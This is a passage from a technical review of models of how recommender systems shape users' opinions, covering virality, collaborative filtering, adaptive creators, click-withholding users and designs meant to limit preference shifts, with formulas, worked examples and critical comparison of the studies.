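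In the simulations that varied the number of positions, κω was 3.5. Users like nearly everything within 0.5 of their opinion, a range that covers about four positions if the scale has nine and about five if it has eleven. By this calculation, a viral video can keep its lead with nine positions but not with eleven, and the simulated results changed at the same point. With eleven positions and κ = 7, ω would have to exceed 0.51 for a viral video to keep its lead, and the simulated threshold was about 0.5. The calculation ignores differences in watch time and doesn't estimate how likely a video is to take the lead.

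Davidson and Ye compare the two-position case to American two-party politics and suggest that a multiparty system would be much less polarised. But the range from three to nine positions depends on the recommender's settings. With κ = 14, a video went viral even with 21 positions.

### Why the viral video is neutral

The viral videos in these simulations were almost always neutral or close to it, which is why virality brought people's opinions closer together. Davidson and Ye point out that popular memes and jokes are often inoffensive too. However, several features of the model give neutral videos an advantage.

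A video at 0 has a larger potential audience than a video at +1. Users within 0.7 of a video have roughly a one-half or better chance of liking it. About 95% of the neutral population starts within that distance of a video at 0, compared with only 24% for a video at +1.

The watch-time formula also helps. A neutral video has position 0, so the product of opinion and position is always 0 and every user watches exactly half of the video. Davidson and Ye list this as a limitation because it holds down engagement with neutral content. But watching half of a video gives a watch-time score of 0.92, and watching all of it gives barely more, so the recommender hardly penalises neutral videos.

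Half a video is also enough to change a committed user's mind. Someone whose opinion and prejudice are 0.8 likes a neutral video with a probability of only 16%. After one showing, though, her opinion is

0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.44

and the next time she likes the video with a probability of 99%. If the system shows her nothing else, the resting-point formula gives an anchoring share of 0.1/0.55, so she settles at 0.15. A feed of neutral videos would shrink every opinion to 18% of the prejudice in the same way. It is hard to believe that real partisans would change so readily.

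With an even number of positions, no video is neutral. With four, the mildest videos are at -⅓ and +⅓. If the one at +⅓ takes over and reaches everyone all the time, users who began at 0 end up at 0.28, and so does the average of the neutral population. Polarisation falls because people have moved closer together, and radicalisation falls too. Neither measure isolates the shift of the whole population to one side of the issue, and chance may have decided which side.

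In their abstract, Davidson and Ye say they would expect a radicalised population if an extreme video went viral, although they never observed this. They also never saw two videos go viral among opposing groups, except when only two positions were available. They attribute this to the recommender adding up likes from all users. If it counted likes separately within groups of similar users, each side could have its own viral video.

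### What an unchanged distribution means

Davidson and Ye present the settings with many positions as consistent with Lanzetti and colleagues, who they say found that the recommender left the opinion distribution unchanged. Their summary omits the conditions for that result. In Lanzetti and colleagues' example of an unchanged distribution, prejudices have no weight and the content has the same distribution as the users' initial opinions. Their formula for a system that never explores also allows an unchanged distribution when prejudices and content both have weight, but only if the content is more widely spread than the initial opinions. In their illustrative simulation, the distribution moves clearly towards the content.

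The reasons for stability also differ. In Lanzetti and colleagues' example, individual users' opinions may change a lot, but the changes cancel out. Davidson and Ye attribute their result to the range of videos, which lets the recommender find one close to each user's initial opinion. If they are right, individual opinions hardly change either, but they measured only the population and so cannot confirm this. Their abstract's claim that a greater variety of content is "ineffective in changing user opinions" is therefore stronger than their evidence, which concerns only the overall spread of opinions.

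### Popularity rankings with real participants

In *Opinion Dynamics via Search Engines (and other Algorithmic Gatekeepers)*, Germano and Sobbrio (2018) model a search engine and find that ranking by popularity tends to pool what different people know, if users give it enough positive feedback. Personalisation has the opposite effect. They also find an "advantage of the fewer", meaning that websites reporting something attract more total traffic when there are few of them than when there are many, even if what they report is false. This cannot happen in Davidson and Ye's simulations, because every position has exactly one video. On a real platform, moderate users might spread their likes over hundreds of moderate videos, while fringe users concentrate theirs on a few extreme ones.

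*Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on popularity rankings with 1,534 American participants. Participants saw a list of ten articles about the same event, two from each of five political camps. Each participant clicked on one article and could then say whether they would like or share it. These choices changed the order of the list for later participants. About 250 choices shaped each of the 24 separate rankings.

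Half of the rankings were the same for everyone and counted only clicks. The other half were separate for left-wing, centrist and right-wing participants, and a like or share added as much popularity as 100 further clicks. The average places in the list, where 1 is the top, were:

| Ranking | Extreme left | Moderate left | Centre | Moderate right | Extreme right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared, clicks only | 6.0 | 4.7 | 2.4 | 6.7 | 7.7 |
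| Personalised, for the left | 4.1 | 3.3 | 3.9 | 7.6 | 8.7 |
| Personalised, for the centre | 5.9 | 6.1 | 3.1 | 5.7 | 6.6 |
| Personalised, for the right | 7.7 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 4.0 | 3.2 |

The shared ranking supports Davidson and Ye's result. Centrist articles rose to the top even though the views of participants in an earlier round of the study, recruited from the same platform, were concentrated towards the extremes. With the personalised rankings, left-wing and right-wing participants clicked about 20% more often on extreme articles from their own side, and these extra clicks mostly replaced clicks on centrist news.

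In Davidson and Ye's simulations, users like a video according to its distance from their opinion, so moderates give likes as readily as extremists. But in the earlier round, with 432 participants, people at the two extremes liked or shared about half of the articles they opened, compared with 30% to 40% for everyone else. A recommender that measures popularity by likes, as Davidson and Ye's does, would therefore give extreme users more influence over what goes viral.

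The experiment changed personalisation and the reward for likes together, so it cannot show which mattered more. D'Ignazi and colleagues separated them in simulations based on the participants' behaviour. Both made the clicked articles more extreme and polarised, and personalisation had the larger effect. *Ranking for Engagement*, a theoretical paper by Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio (2025), similarly finds that giving likes and shares more weight increases engagement but also polarisation and misinformation.

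D'Ignazi and colleagues used only three rankings for each combination of topic and method, and their results varied by topic. Clicks became significantly more extreme for gender policies, vaccination and immigration but not for climate change, and more polarised for every topic except gender policies. The experiment shows that a shared ranking can bring centrist articles to the top. It measured clicks but not changes in opinion, so it does not test whether reading those articles draws people's opinions together.

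## Adding collaborative filtering, content creators and strategic users

In the founding models, the recommender keeps a separate record for each user, the supply of content is fixed, and users click without considering how the content affects them. On real platforms, recommenders pool data across users, creators adjust their work to their audience, and some users hold back clicks to limit the system's influence. Researchers have added each of these features to models of the feedback loop.

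### Learning from similar users

Bellina, Castellano and colleagues (2023), in *The effect of Collaborative–Filtering based Recommendation Algorithms on Opinion Polarization*, model the version of collaborative filtering that compares users with one another. Each user has a click count for every item. All counts start at the same small value, so nobody has a taste or a prejudice at the outset. At each step, one random user u clicks on exactly one item, and her chance of choosing item i is

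Σᵥ [s(u,v)^a / Σ_w s(u,w)^a] × [r(v,i)^b / Σⱼ r(v,j)^b]

The sum runs over all users v, including u. The first bracket is the influence of user v, which grows with the similarity s(u,v) between the click histories of u and v. Similarity is 1 if both users have divided their clicks among items in the same proportions and 0 if they have clicked no items in common. The second bracket is the weight of item i in v's history, where r(v,i) is the number of times v has clicked i. The similarity bias a gives extra influence to the most similar users, and the popularity bias b gives extra weight to the items a user has clicked most. Setting both to 1 gives the textbook algorithm.

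Suppose there are two users and two items. The first user has clicked on item A eight times and item B twice, and the second user has done the opposite. Their similarity is 0.47. The first user's chance of clicking on A next is:

| Similarity bias a | Popularity bias b | Chance of clicking on A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.89 |

So far, 80% of her clicks have gone to A. That share tends to rise only in the last row, where the chance exceeds 80%. In the other rows, the second user's history shifts her clicks back towards B.

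Bellina and colleagues find three long-run outcomes for large populations:

- Disorder, if b is below 1. Everyone ends up clicking on all items equally often.
- Consensus, if b is above 1 and a is below 1. Everyone ends up clicking on the same single item.
- Polarisation, if both are above 1. Users split into groups, each of which clicks on only one item.

The threshold for b is easiest to see for a user who follows only her own history. If she has given 60% of her clicks to one of two items, she clicks that item next with probability 0.69 when b = 2, so its lead grows. When b = 0.5, the probability is 0.55, and the lead shrinks.

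Whether a minority can survive depends on whether a is above the threshold. Suppose 10 users out of 100 have settled on item A and the other 90 on item B, and each user's history keeps a trace of 0.001 of other items. The similarity between the groups is then about 0.001. With a = 0.5, each majority user has a weight of 0.03, and the 90 of them reduce a minority user's chance of clicking on A to 0.78, so the minority dissolves. With a = 2, each majority user has a weight of one millionth, and the minority persists.

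Consensus remains possible when a is above 1, but a large population almost never reaches it. If everyone follows only their own history, N users all choose the same item out of M with probability M^(1-N), or one in 10,000 for five users and ten items. In small populations, polarisation requires a similarity bias somewhat above 1.

The standard algorithm has b = 1, exactly on the border of disorder. Bellina and colleagues call this border an "ideal" regime because recommendations are personal but users do not get stuck on one item, which may be too generous. When a is very large, the border case is equivalent to a Pólya urn, in which one draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour, so early draws have a lasting effect on the proportions. With Bellina and colleagues' initial counts and a catalogue of 500 items, a user's favourite would on average get about 62% of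 her clicks, even though she started with no preference for it.

They also compared the model with listening records from the music site last.fm, using samples of 1,000 to 5,000 users and the 500 or 1,000 most popular artists. They set b to 1 because the real play counts were widely spread, and found that a similarity bias between 1.74 and 1.98 fitted best. The model does not fully reproduce the spread in artists' popularity. The fit also does not show that a recommender caused the pattern, because listeners have tastes of their own, which the model leaves out.

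In this model, users who start out identical can end up with entirely different feeds, which extends the self-fulfilling errors in Rossi and colleagues' model from one reader to whole groups. The model can't confirm that engagement maximisation makes people more extreme, because its items have no positions and a user who gets a turn always clicks, so there is no engagement to raise. If the items were articles at -1 and +1 and readers updated their opinions as in the founding models, consensus would move everyone towards the same end of the scale, and polarisation would move the groups apart.

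### Creators who follow their audience

Lin, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *User-Creator Feature Polarization in Recommender Systems with Dual Influence*, let both users and creators change. A user's preferences and a creator's style are arrows of length one in a space with several dimensions, which could stand for topics. The agreement between two arrows is the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and -1 if they are opposite. At each step:

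1. The recommender shows each user one creator by softmax selection, with agreement as the score and sharpness κ.
2. The user's arrow u becomes u + h × f × v, rescaled to length one. Here v is the creator's arrow, h is the user's update rate, and f has the same sign as their agreement.
3. The creator's arrow moves towards the users in the audience who like the content and away from those who dislike it, at the creator's own update rate.

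Disliked content therefore repels users, which cannot happen in the founding models. If the arrows of a user and a creator start 60° apart, both rates are 0.1, and f equals the agreement, one recommendation reduces the angle to 53°. With the same settings, a starting angle of 120° grows to 127°.

The main result (Theorem 3.3) is that such a system almost always ends in one of two states. Either all users and creators point in nearly the same direction, or they form two camps that point in opposite directions. The theorem requires that:

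- every creator always has at least some minimum chance of reaching every user
- users' reactions to content they like or dislike never fall below some minimum strength L
- the user rate is below 0.5, and the creator rate is at most half the user rate times L
- creators respond only to whether users like or dislike them, not to how much.

In the proof, Lin and colleagues show that from almost any starting point, some finite sequence of recommendations leads to one of these end states. Every such sequence has a positive probability, and the system cannot leave an end state, so it must eventually reach one.

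Convergence could take a very long time. With 50 creators, 100 users and κ = 1, the minimum chance of any one recommendation is about 0.0027, so the proof guarantees only a probability of about 10^-257 that a given set of recommendations occurs in a single step. Lin and colleagues leave the speed of convergence as an open question, so the evidence that the theorem matters in practice comes from simulations. Their simulations had 10 dimensions, ran for 1,000 steps and broke some of the theorem's conditions, but nearly all still polarised.

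#### Why more variety in the feed can backfire

In this model, showing a small share of content at random, as platforms often do, does not prevent polarisation, because it guarantees the minimum chance that the theorem needs. A bonus for items that differ from those a user saw recently does not prevent it either. With preferences and styles fitted to film ratings from the MovieLens website, a larger bonus made the system more polarised. De Pasquale and colleagues find in a simulation that occasional contrasting content weakens the loop, but the content in their simulation does not adapt to its audience.

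Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to how much the creators' audiences overlap. If recommendations are nearly random, all creators reach similar users and so move in similar directions. Sharper selection gives creators more distinct audiences, and polarisation was slower in the simulations when κ was higher.

The most effective remedy they tested was top-k truncation, which limits each user's recommendations to the k creators who suit her best. If each cluster contains k creators, nobody in it ever sees content from outside, so the clusters can last forever. With 50 creators and k = 5, ten clusters can coexist. The simulations with κ = 1 gave:

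| Creators available to each user (k) | Tendency to polarisation | Variety within a user's feed | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.76 |
| 25 | 0.91 | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| 20 | 0.68 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Tendency to polarisation is the average agreement between creators, ignoring its sign. Random arrows in 10 dimensions would score about 0.27, so with k = 1 the creators remain as varied as they were at the start. But each user's feed then has no variety, so by the usual definition everyone is in a filter bubble. The platform is diverse only because the bubbles differ from one another.

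#### Measures that mislead

A common measure of diversity is the average distance between creators. It can be higher on a polarised platform than on a varied one, because two equal and opposite camps are far apart on average. In one simulation, the tendency to polarisation was 0.99 and the average distance was 1.00. In a less polarised simulation, with a tendency of 0.81, the average distance was only 0.72. Lin and colleagues introduced their own measure for this reason.

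Their measure also cannot distinguish two hostile camps from complete agreement. Another design they tested never shows users content they would dislike. In the simulation with otherwise random recommendations, its tendency to polarisation was 0.99, but the average distance between creators was only 0.03, so nearly all of them had converged on one style. This is probably because the filter removes every encounter that pushes people apart. The two opposing camps therefore seem to depend on the assumption that disliked content repels people. A much stricter filter, which allowed only creators within 45° of the user, reduced the tendency to 0.33.

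#### What creators change in the original finding

The usual advice is to add more random exploration, which reduces the recommender's influence on opinion in the one-user model. In this model, more exploration promotes polarisation by helping everyone converge on a single line. The model does not address radicalisation because all arrows have the same length. Users can change direction but not become more or less extreme.

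The outcome also depends on how freely users change. When Lin and colleagues fixed some dimensions of each user's arrow to represent traits such as age, the system polarised less. In *Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization*, Schüepp, Dörfler and colleagues (2026) give users and creators permanent prejudices and add a social network. They still find that a recommender that greedily maximises satisfaction makes creators cluster. *Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks* (2026) argues more generally that models like Lin and colleagues' miss how conversation in ordinary language forms opinions, because they rely on mathematical update rules.

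With the opinion update of the founding models, adaptive creators need not make anyone more extreme. Suppose one creator serves a fixed audience whose members all have the same anchoring share η, and always takes the audience's average opinion as the position of the next item. Once opinions have settled,

average opinion = η × average prejudice + (1-η) × average opinion

This is possible only if the average opinion equals the average prejudice, so the creator also ends up at the average prejudice. If the audience instead clicks by the rule of Rossi and colleagues, the creator gets the most clicks at whichever end of the scale the audience leans towards. Creators who pursue clicks would then supply the extreme articles that the one-user model assumes are available.

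### Users who hold back clicks

Mollabagher and Naghizadeh study "reactive" users, who know that content changes their opinions and sometimes refuse it for that reason. Their click-only update has two cases:

after a click: next opinion = αx₀ + βx(t) + γp(t)

after a refusal: next opinion = (αx₀ + βx(t))/(α+β)

A refusal multiplies the distance between her opinion and her prejudice by β/(α+β). Mollabagher and Naghizadeh assume that α is at least as large as β, so each refusal removes at least half of the distance. They justify this return to the prejudice by "hedonic adaptation", the idea that people go back to a baseline after a temporary change. With the weights that Rossi and colleagues use in several simulations (α = 0.15 and β = 0.70), a refusal would remove only about 18% of the distance, so holding back clicks would protect users much more slowly.

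#### Three clicking policies

In the first version of the model, the platform repeats one item and the user divides time into blocks of equal length. She clicks on every recommendation in the first part of each block and refuses the rest. Under the fixed policy, the clicking part always has the same length, and if she clicks throughout, her opinion ends at the usual resting point. Under the decreasing policy, she shortens the clicking part after every block until she stops clicking, and her opinion returns to her prejudice. Under the adaptive policy, she shortens it only if her opinion at the end of a block differs from her prejudice by more than some tolerance.

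Mollabagher and Naghizadeh illustrate the policies with a user whose prejudice is -1 and a platform that always recommends an item at +1. The weights are α = 0.25, β = 0.20 and γ = 0.55. Each block has eight steps, the tolerance is 0.1, and the adaptive user cuts her clicking by three steps at a time. The user's utility gives equal weight to the benefit of clicking and to keeping her final opinion close to her prejudice. The formulas give these long-run values:

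| Policy | Items clicked | Opinion at the end of a block | Average opinion | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always click | 8 in 8 | 0.38 | 0.38 | -0.22 |
| Decreasing | none | -1.00 | -1.00 | 0 |
| Adaptive | 2 in 8 | -0.99 | -0.57 | 0.10 |

The adaptive policy has the highest utility, but this is partly because the tolerance and the utility depend on the user's opinion only at the end of a block. Two clicks move her opinion from -0.99 to 0.32, across the midpoint, and six refusals bring it back. On average, her opinion is 0.43 away from her prejudice, over four times the tolerance. If the utility used this average distance instead of the final distance, the adaptive policy's utility would be -0.11, and giving up clicking altogether would be better.

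#### Influence that arrives through friends

In *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, Mollabagher and Naghizadeh add a social network and make clicks random. The weight β now applies to the average opinion of the people the user listens to, possibly including herself. She clicks with some probability. Whenever her opinion is at or beyond the tolerance, she divides that probability by a fixed factor, such as 1.2, and she never raises it again.

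They prove that her clicking probability almost surely falls to zero (Proposition 2), so in the long run the policy amounts to leaving the platform. The result assumes that the platform always recommends the same item, everyone else always clicks, she has no influence on the others, and constant clicking would take her past the tolerance. As long as her clicking probability stays above some level, a long run of clicks will eventually take her past the tolerance and trigger another cut.

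Even then, the recommender still influences her through other people. Suppose everyone has a prejudice of -1, the platform always recommends an item at +1, and the weights are α = 0.4, β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5. In a large population where everyone listens equally to everyone else, the long-run opinions are:

| User's behaviour | Long-run opinion |
|---|---|
| Always clicks | 0.11 |
| Clicks on 90% of items | 0.02 |
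| Has stopped clicking | -0.78 |

The user who has stopped clicking is still 0.22 away from her prejudice because her friends' opinions have moved. No clicking policy could keep her closer to it.

Her choice of policy depends on how much she values the content. If each click is worth 1 to her, then in the long run the adaptive policy is better than clicking on 90% of items when the benefit of clicking has less than 47% of the weight in her utility. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh also derive a condition under which the adaptive policy is better over a limited period, and confirm it in five-step simulations.

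They then simulated 10,000 users who all follow the same policy. With fixed clicking, the opinion distribution again moved substantially towards the content distribution. With adaptive clicking, it stayed close to what social influence alone would have produced.

A user who withholds clicks therefore weakens the effect of recommendations on her opinions, and the platform earns less from her than from a user who always clicks. But the proofs only cover a platform that repeats one item whatever the user does, so they do not show how well she could resist a recommender that adapts to raise engagement.

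Simulations with an adaptive recommender do not settle the question either. In the network version, the platform tries a new item every five steps and otherwise repeats the one with the highest click rate. But the probability that a user clicks at any moment does not depend on which item she sees, so click rates are a poor measure of her taste. She also does not try to train the recommender, for example by clicking on moderate articles to receive more of them. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh cite other models in which users click strategically to influence later recommendations, but those models leave out opinion change.

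## Recommender designs meant to limit changes of opinion

A user who withholds clicks is only partly protected, because the feed still influences her through her friends' opinions. Changing the recommender could protect everyone at once, so several research groups have given it a second objective besides engagement. They disagree about which changes of opinion are harmful.

### A guaranteed place for other views

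De Pasquale and colleagues start from their extreme loop, in which users see only content from whichever end of the scale (0 to 1) is nearer to their own opinion. Their simplest remedy replaces a share of this content with items at random positions on the scale, much as a higher ε does in the one-user model. They simulated 100 users over 30 steps, with initial opinions between 0.3 and 0.7, and averaged the results of 200 trials. The more random content users saw, the less polarised and less engaged they became.

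Because these users have no prejudice, each one's average opinion in the long run equals the average position of her feed. If 20% of the feed is random, a user who stays above the midpoint gets an average position of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9, and one who stays below it gets 0.1. The two sides end up 0.8 apart, instead of 1 without the random content, although the groups' averages began only 0.2 apart. De Pasquale and colleagues assume engagement is proportional to opinion times position. With equal numbers on each side, average engagement falls from 0.50 to 0.41, or by 18%.

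They call randomisation crude because a random item may not interest the user. A better system would set a minimum exposure for each viewpoint and then build the most relevant list that meets it. Exposure means the number of items from a viewpoint, with each item weighted by the chance that the user looks far enough down the list to see it.

Suppose a supporter clicks on 80% of supportive articles and 20% of hostile ones, and a fifth of her feed must be hostile. If the hostile articles are chosen at random, her click-through rate is 68%. If the system instead picks hostile articles on subjects she enjoys, and she clicks on 35% of those, the rate is 71%. The average position of her feed is the same in both cases, so the resting-point formula gives the same opinion. The aggregator in the one-user model could not raise clicks this way because its articles differed only in position.

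The platform can meet the minimum over time rather than in every list. A simple controller can raise an article's score in proportion to how far its viewpoint has fallen behind schedule, which lets the platform show opposing views when doing so loses few clicks. De Pasquale and colleagues argue that minimum exposure has a benefit for opinions, but they simulate it for a different problem, in which creators leave when too few people see their work.

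### Aiming at the neighbours' average

Schüepp and colleagues use the social network to decide what each user sees. At every step, their recommender:

1. averages the current opinions of the user and of everyone who can influence her through at most d steps in the network
2. finds the few creators whose positions lie closest to this average
3. offers her those creators, from whom she picks one by softmax selection.

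With d = 0, the feed is fully personal. If a user at 0.9 listens to two people at 0.5 and 0.1, setting d = 1 makes the system look for creators near 0.5 instead.

They judge the result by two measures. Satisfaction is the average distance between a user's opinion and the content she consumes, with a minus sign, so the best possible value is 0. For clustering, a standard algorithm first sorts users into groups with similar opinions. Each user then gets a silhouette score:

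silhouette = (outer distance - inner distance) / the larger of the two

A user's inner distance is her average distance from the rest of her group, and her outer distance is her average distance from the nearest other group. The clustering measure is the average silhouette, which is close to 1 when the groups are tight and far apart.

Neither measure detects extreme opinions. Four users with opinions of -0.11, -0.09, 0.09 and 0.11 nearly agree, but their average silhouette is 0.90. Multiplying every opinion by nine puts two users near each end of the scale and leaves the average silhouette at 0.90. Satisfaction is equally high whether the system has found content that suits a user or has moved the user's opinion towards its content.

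Schüepp and colleagues' main theorem covers a simpler case, in which every user always gets the same creator. Opinions then settle, and the more weight a user gives to the social network, the less weight the recommended content has. This trade-off largely follows from the proof's assumption that the two weights add to 1. The result also concerns only direct influence, but friends can pass on the influence of their own feeds.

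A second result applies when there are no social ties and creators never change. Full personalisation then assigns each user to one creator permanently, and her opinion moves steadily closer to that creator's.

The first simulation had 600 users, 50 creators and two topics. Each user had 11 influencers on average, mostly people with similar opinions. With d = 0, users formed distinct groups around creators, and the groups became tighter over time. With d = 6, the groups dissolved but satisfaction was much lower. The best compromise was d = 3, where clustering fell sharply and satisfaction stayed high.

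In a network this small, six steps probably reach most users, so with d = 6 nearly everyone would see content close to the overall average, as in the shared feed of Sprenger and colleagues. The best value of d should therefore depend on how densely people are connected. When Schüepp and colleagues raised the average number of influencers to 21, clustering fell even with d = 0.

Their second test used the real friendships of 4,039 Facebook users but synthetic opinions. They divided the network into 34 communities, gave each a random position on three topics and placed its members' opinions near that position. The researchers therefore built in the agreement between friends. They then compared the opinions after 20 steps for d = 0 and d = 3.

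### Slower learning and fewer repeats

Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, study a system that describes each user and each item by a list of numbers. The better the two lists match, the higher the predicted chance that the user will like the item. Their key assumption is that her real preferences are always slightly stronger than the prediction. At a sensitivity they often use, her actual chance of liking an item is 83% when the predicted chance is 67%, and 17% when the predicted chance is 33%. The system raises or lowers its estimates to match, but her real preferences then become stronger again.

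They prove that the user and system can stop changing only if the user is completely indifferent to every item, and that any slight preference grows. The proof assumes only that every item has some chance of appearing, so it also applies to a random feed. In the founding models, by contrast, a balanced random feed makes an anchored user's opinion less extreme.

Removing content from the whole platform did little to stop this growth in simulations. Even with the share of problematic items in a catalogue of 100,000 cut from 1% to as little as 0.1%, the recommender still found the remaining ones and showed them more and more often to interested users. Amplification was weaker when the system learned more and more slowly from each user's reactions. That result may be partly due to the model, which ties a user's real preferences to the system's estimate of them. A real user's preferences might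 keep changing after the estimate had stopped tracking them.

Kalimeris and colleagues also ran a three-week experiment on Facebook's video recommender. It concerned videos with borderline nudity, which Facebook's rules allow, not political opinions. Users qualified if such videos made up more than 25% of what they saw over a week. The researchers multiplied these videos' scores by 0.1 for 37,000 users and used another 37,000 as a control group. The gap in exposure between the two groups widened over time, and the treated users' likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2%.

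So a recommender can limit exposure to one kind of content without losing engagement, at least among people who see a lot of it. Kalimeris and colleagues conclude that repeated exposure had given these users a worse experience. Another possible explanation is that people watch such videos but hesitate to like or comment on them publicly, in which case interactions could rise even if watch time fell. The experiment did not measure whether anyone's preferences changed.

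### Penalising predicted shifts

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, try to predict how a recommender would change people before a platform launches it. They model preferences in general, of which political opinions could be one kind. Their method has four steps:

1. Train a neural network on logs of past recommendations and choices, so that it can infer how each user's preferences change.
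2. Let simulated users interact with the new recommender and track their preferences.
3. Compare the changes with "safe shifts", which are changes that the designers trust not to be particularly harmful.
4. Train the recommender to score well by the user's current preferences, by her initial ones and by those she would have developed with random recommendations.

The last two standards discourage manipulation. If a system changes someone's taste to make her easier to please, its later items will suit her new taste but not her original one.

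They tested the method on simulated users whose preferences are directions on a circle. Users whose preferences lie near either of two particular directions choose more predictably, which gives a recommender a reason to push people there. The table compares short-sighted systems, which maximise immediate reward, with long-term systems, which plan ahead. Each figure is a total per user:

| Recommender | Engagement by current preferences | By initial preferences | By preferences under random recommendations |
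|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | -0.08 | -1.09 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The penalty reduces the long-term system's engagement by 30%, which Carroll and colleagues describe as a slight loss. With the penalty, the long-term system gets only 8% less engagement than the short-sighted system without one. The penalty raises the short-sighted system's engagement.

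The last row also shows that, as a side effect, the system keeps recommending items that suit users' initial preferences better than their current ones.

These figures come from systems trained directly on the simulated users, whereas a platform would have to train on its learned model of users. With that kind of training, the penalty reduced the long-term system's engagement by 14%. The learned model overestimated the unpenalised system's combined score on the three standards, at 7.17 compared with a true score of 3.36. It still ranked the penalised system higher, and the ranking is what a platform would most need to know when choosing between the two.

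### Changing who hears from whom

A platform can also limit polarisation by changing how much users see of one another's posts. *Optimizing Social Network Interventions via Hypergradient-Based Recommender System Design* (Kühne, De Pasquale and colleagues, 2025) treats the weight of each social tie as adjustable. In its version of the Friedkin-Johnsen model, a user's settled opinion is a weighted average of her prejudice and the opinions of the people she follows. Her prejudice has weight 1, and each of those people's opinions has the weight of her tie to that person.

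Take two users with prejudices of 1 and 0 and a tie of weight w in both directions. Their opinions settle 1/(1+2w) apart. Disagreement is the weight of the tie times the squared distance between their opinions:

disagreement = w/(1+2w)²

At w = 1, the opinions are 2/3 and 1/3, and disagreement is 0.111. An earlier method by Chitra and Musco assumes that opinions stay fixed while it adjusts the tie. On that assumption, a weaker tie always reduces disagreement, so the method lowers w to 0.8, the lowest value the example allows. The users' opinions then move apart, and disagreement rises to 0.118. The method by Kühne and colleagues accounts for the users' response and raises w to 1.2, which brings the opinions closer and reduces disagreement to 0.104.

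The hypergradient in the title is the rate at which the objective changes with each tie once opinions have responded. For a large network, the method calculates the settled opinions, solves one more set of linear equations to get all these rates, adjusts the ties slightly and repeats these steps.

In a test on data from 553 Reddit users, the method reduced polarisation by 40.2% and disagreement by 21.5%, mainly by strengthening ties between users whose opinions were on opposite sides of the average. Chitra and Musco's method strengthened ties between like-minded users and raised polarisation by 128.7% and disagreement by 41.4%. The opinions came from software that rates the sentiment of posts. Kühne and colleagues inferred the users' prejudices from these opinions by assuming that their opinion model was correct, so the test is weak evidence of how real users would respond.

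A larger test treated about three million scientific papers as users and citations as ties, and gave each user a random prejudice of -1 or +1. A neutral news agency had a limited budget for placing its articles in users' feeds. The best placement took about 11 minutes to find and reduced the average squared opinion by 38.6%. Kühne and colleagues call this quantity polarisation, but it measures how far opinions are from zero, and therefore radicalisation.

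Minimising disagreement can separate people. In the two-user formula, disagreement is zero when the users never hear from each other and highest when the strength of their tie, w, is 0.5. If the tie starts at 0.4, weakening it to 0.32 lowers disagreement from 0.123 to 0.119, so even a method that accounts for the users' response would separate them.

### Comparing the costs

The five designs measure engagement in different ways, if at all, so their costs are hard to compare. They also differ in how much the platform must know:

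| Design | What the platform must know | Effect on engagement |
|---|---|---|
| More diverse content (De Pasquale and colleagues) | Which side each user takes and, for ranked lists, how relevant each item is to her | Falls as the random share rises |
| Neighbours' average (Schüepp and colleagues) | Current opinions, and who influences whom | Satisfaction falls as d rises |
| Demotion (Kalimeris and colleagues) | How much of the unwanted content each user sees | Up to 2% more interactions |
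| Predicted shifts (Carroll and colleagues) | Logs of recommendations and choices, and how preferences lead to choices | 14% or 30% lower for the long-term system |
| Adjusted ties (Kühne and colleagues) | Every prejudice and every tie | Not part of the objective |

Of the five designs, the one by Kühne and colleagues needs the least information and is the only one its researchers tried on a working platform. In the Reddit test, they limit how far the ties may change and keep each user's total weight on other people constant, so that users notice little difference. They use these limits in place of an engagement measure.

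### Which opinions count as undistorted

A designer needs a baseline to call a change of opinion a distortion. Rossi and colleagues use the opinion the user would reach with a random feed. Carroll and colleagues use both a random feed and the user's initial preferences. Schüepp and colleagues aim the content at the neighbours' average opinion. In the news-agency test, the ideal opinion is zero.

These baselines can recommend opposite actions. Take a user with a prejudice of 0.60 and an anchoring share of one half. Her feed has 65% fully supportive and 35% fully hostile articles, an average position of 0.30, so her average opinion settles at 0.45. Her neighbours' average opinion is 0.80, but to keep the arithmetic simple, they do not influence her directly. Each baseline calls for a different feed:

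| Baseline | Supportive articles needed | Her average opinion | Change to the present feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced random feed | 50% | 0.30 | Fewer supportive articles |
| Initial opinion | 80% | 0.60 | More supportive articles |
| Content at the neighbours' average | 90% | 0.70 | More supportive articles |
| Neutral opinion | 20% | 0 | Fewer supportive articles |

By the first baseline, the present feed has made her too supportive. By the second, it has made her too moderate.

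A random feed depends on which articles are available. If 70% of the platform's articles are supportive, a random feed would bring this user to 0.50, and matching that baseline would mean showing more supportive articles instead of fewer. Creators who cater to their audience can also change the supply, so past recommendations may have shaped the baseline. Carroll and colleagues would ideally compare users with people who could see and take in everything on the platform, but nobody can collect data on such people, so they use random recommendations instead.

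Using the initial opinion avoids this problem but makes every later change suspect, including a change of mind after learning something new. Carroll and colleagues themselves do not want a system that tries to keep preferences static. The "initial" opinion is also only the first one on record, and it may already reflect years of recommendations.

Using the average opinion of a user's neighbours in the social network as the standard can reduce clustering across the network, but a lone moderate among radicals would get radical content. A penalty on distance from zero treats the midpoint of the opinion scale as the best opinion on every issue. On a question with a well-established answer, such as whether a vaccine works, it would penalise well-informed people for being sure.

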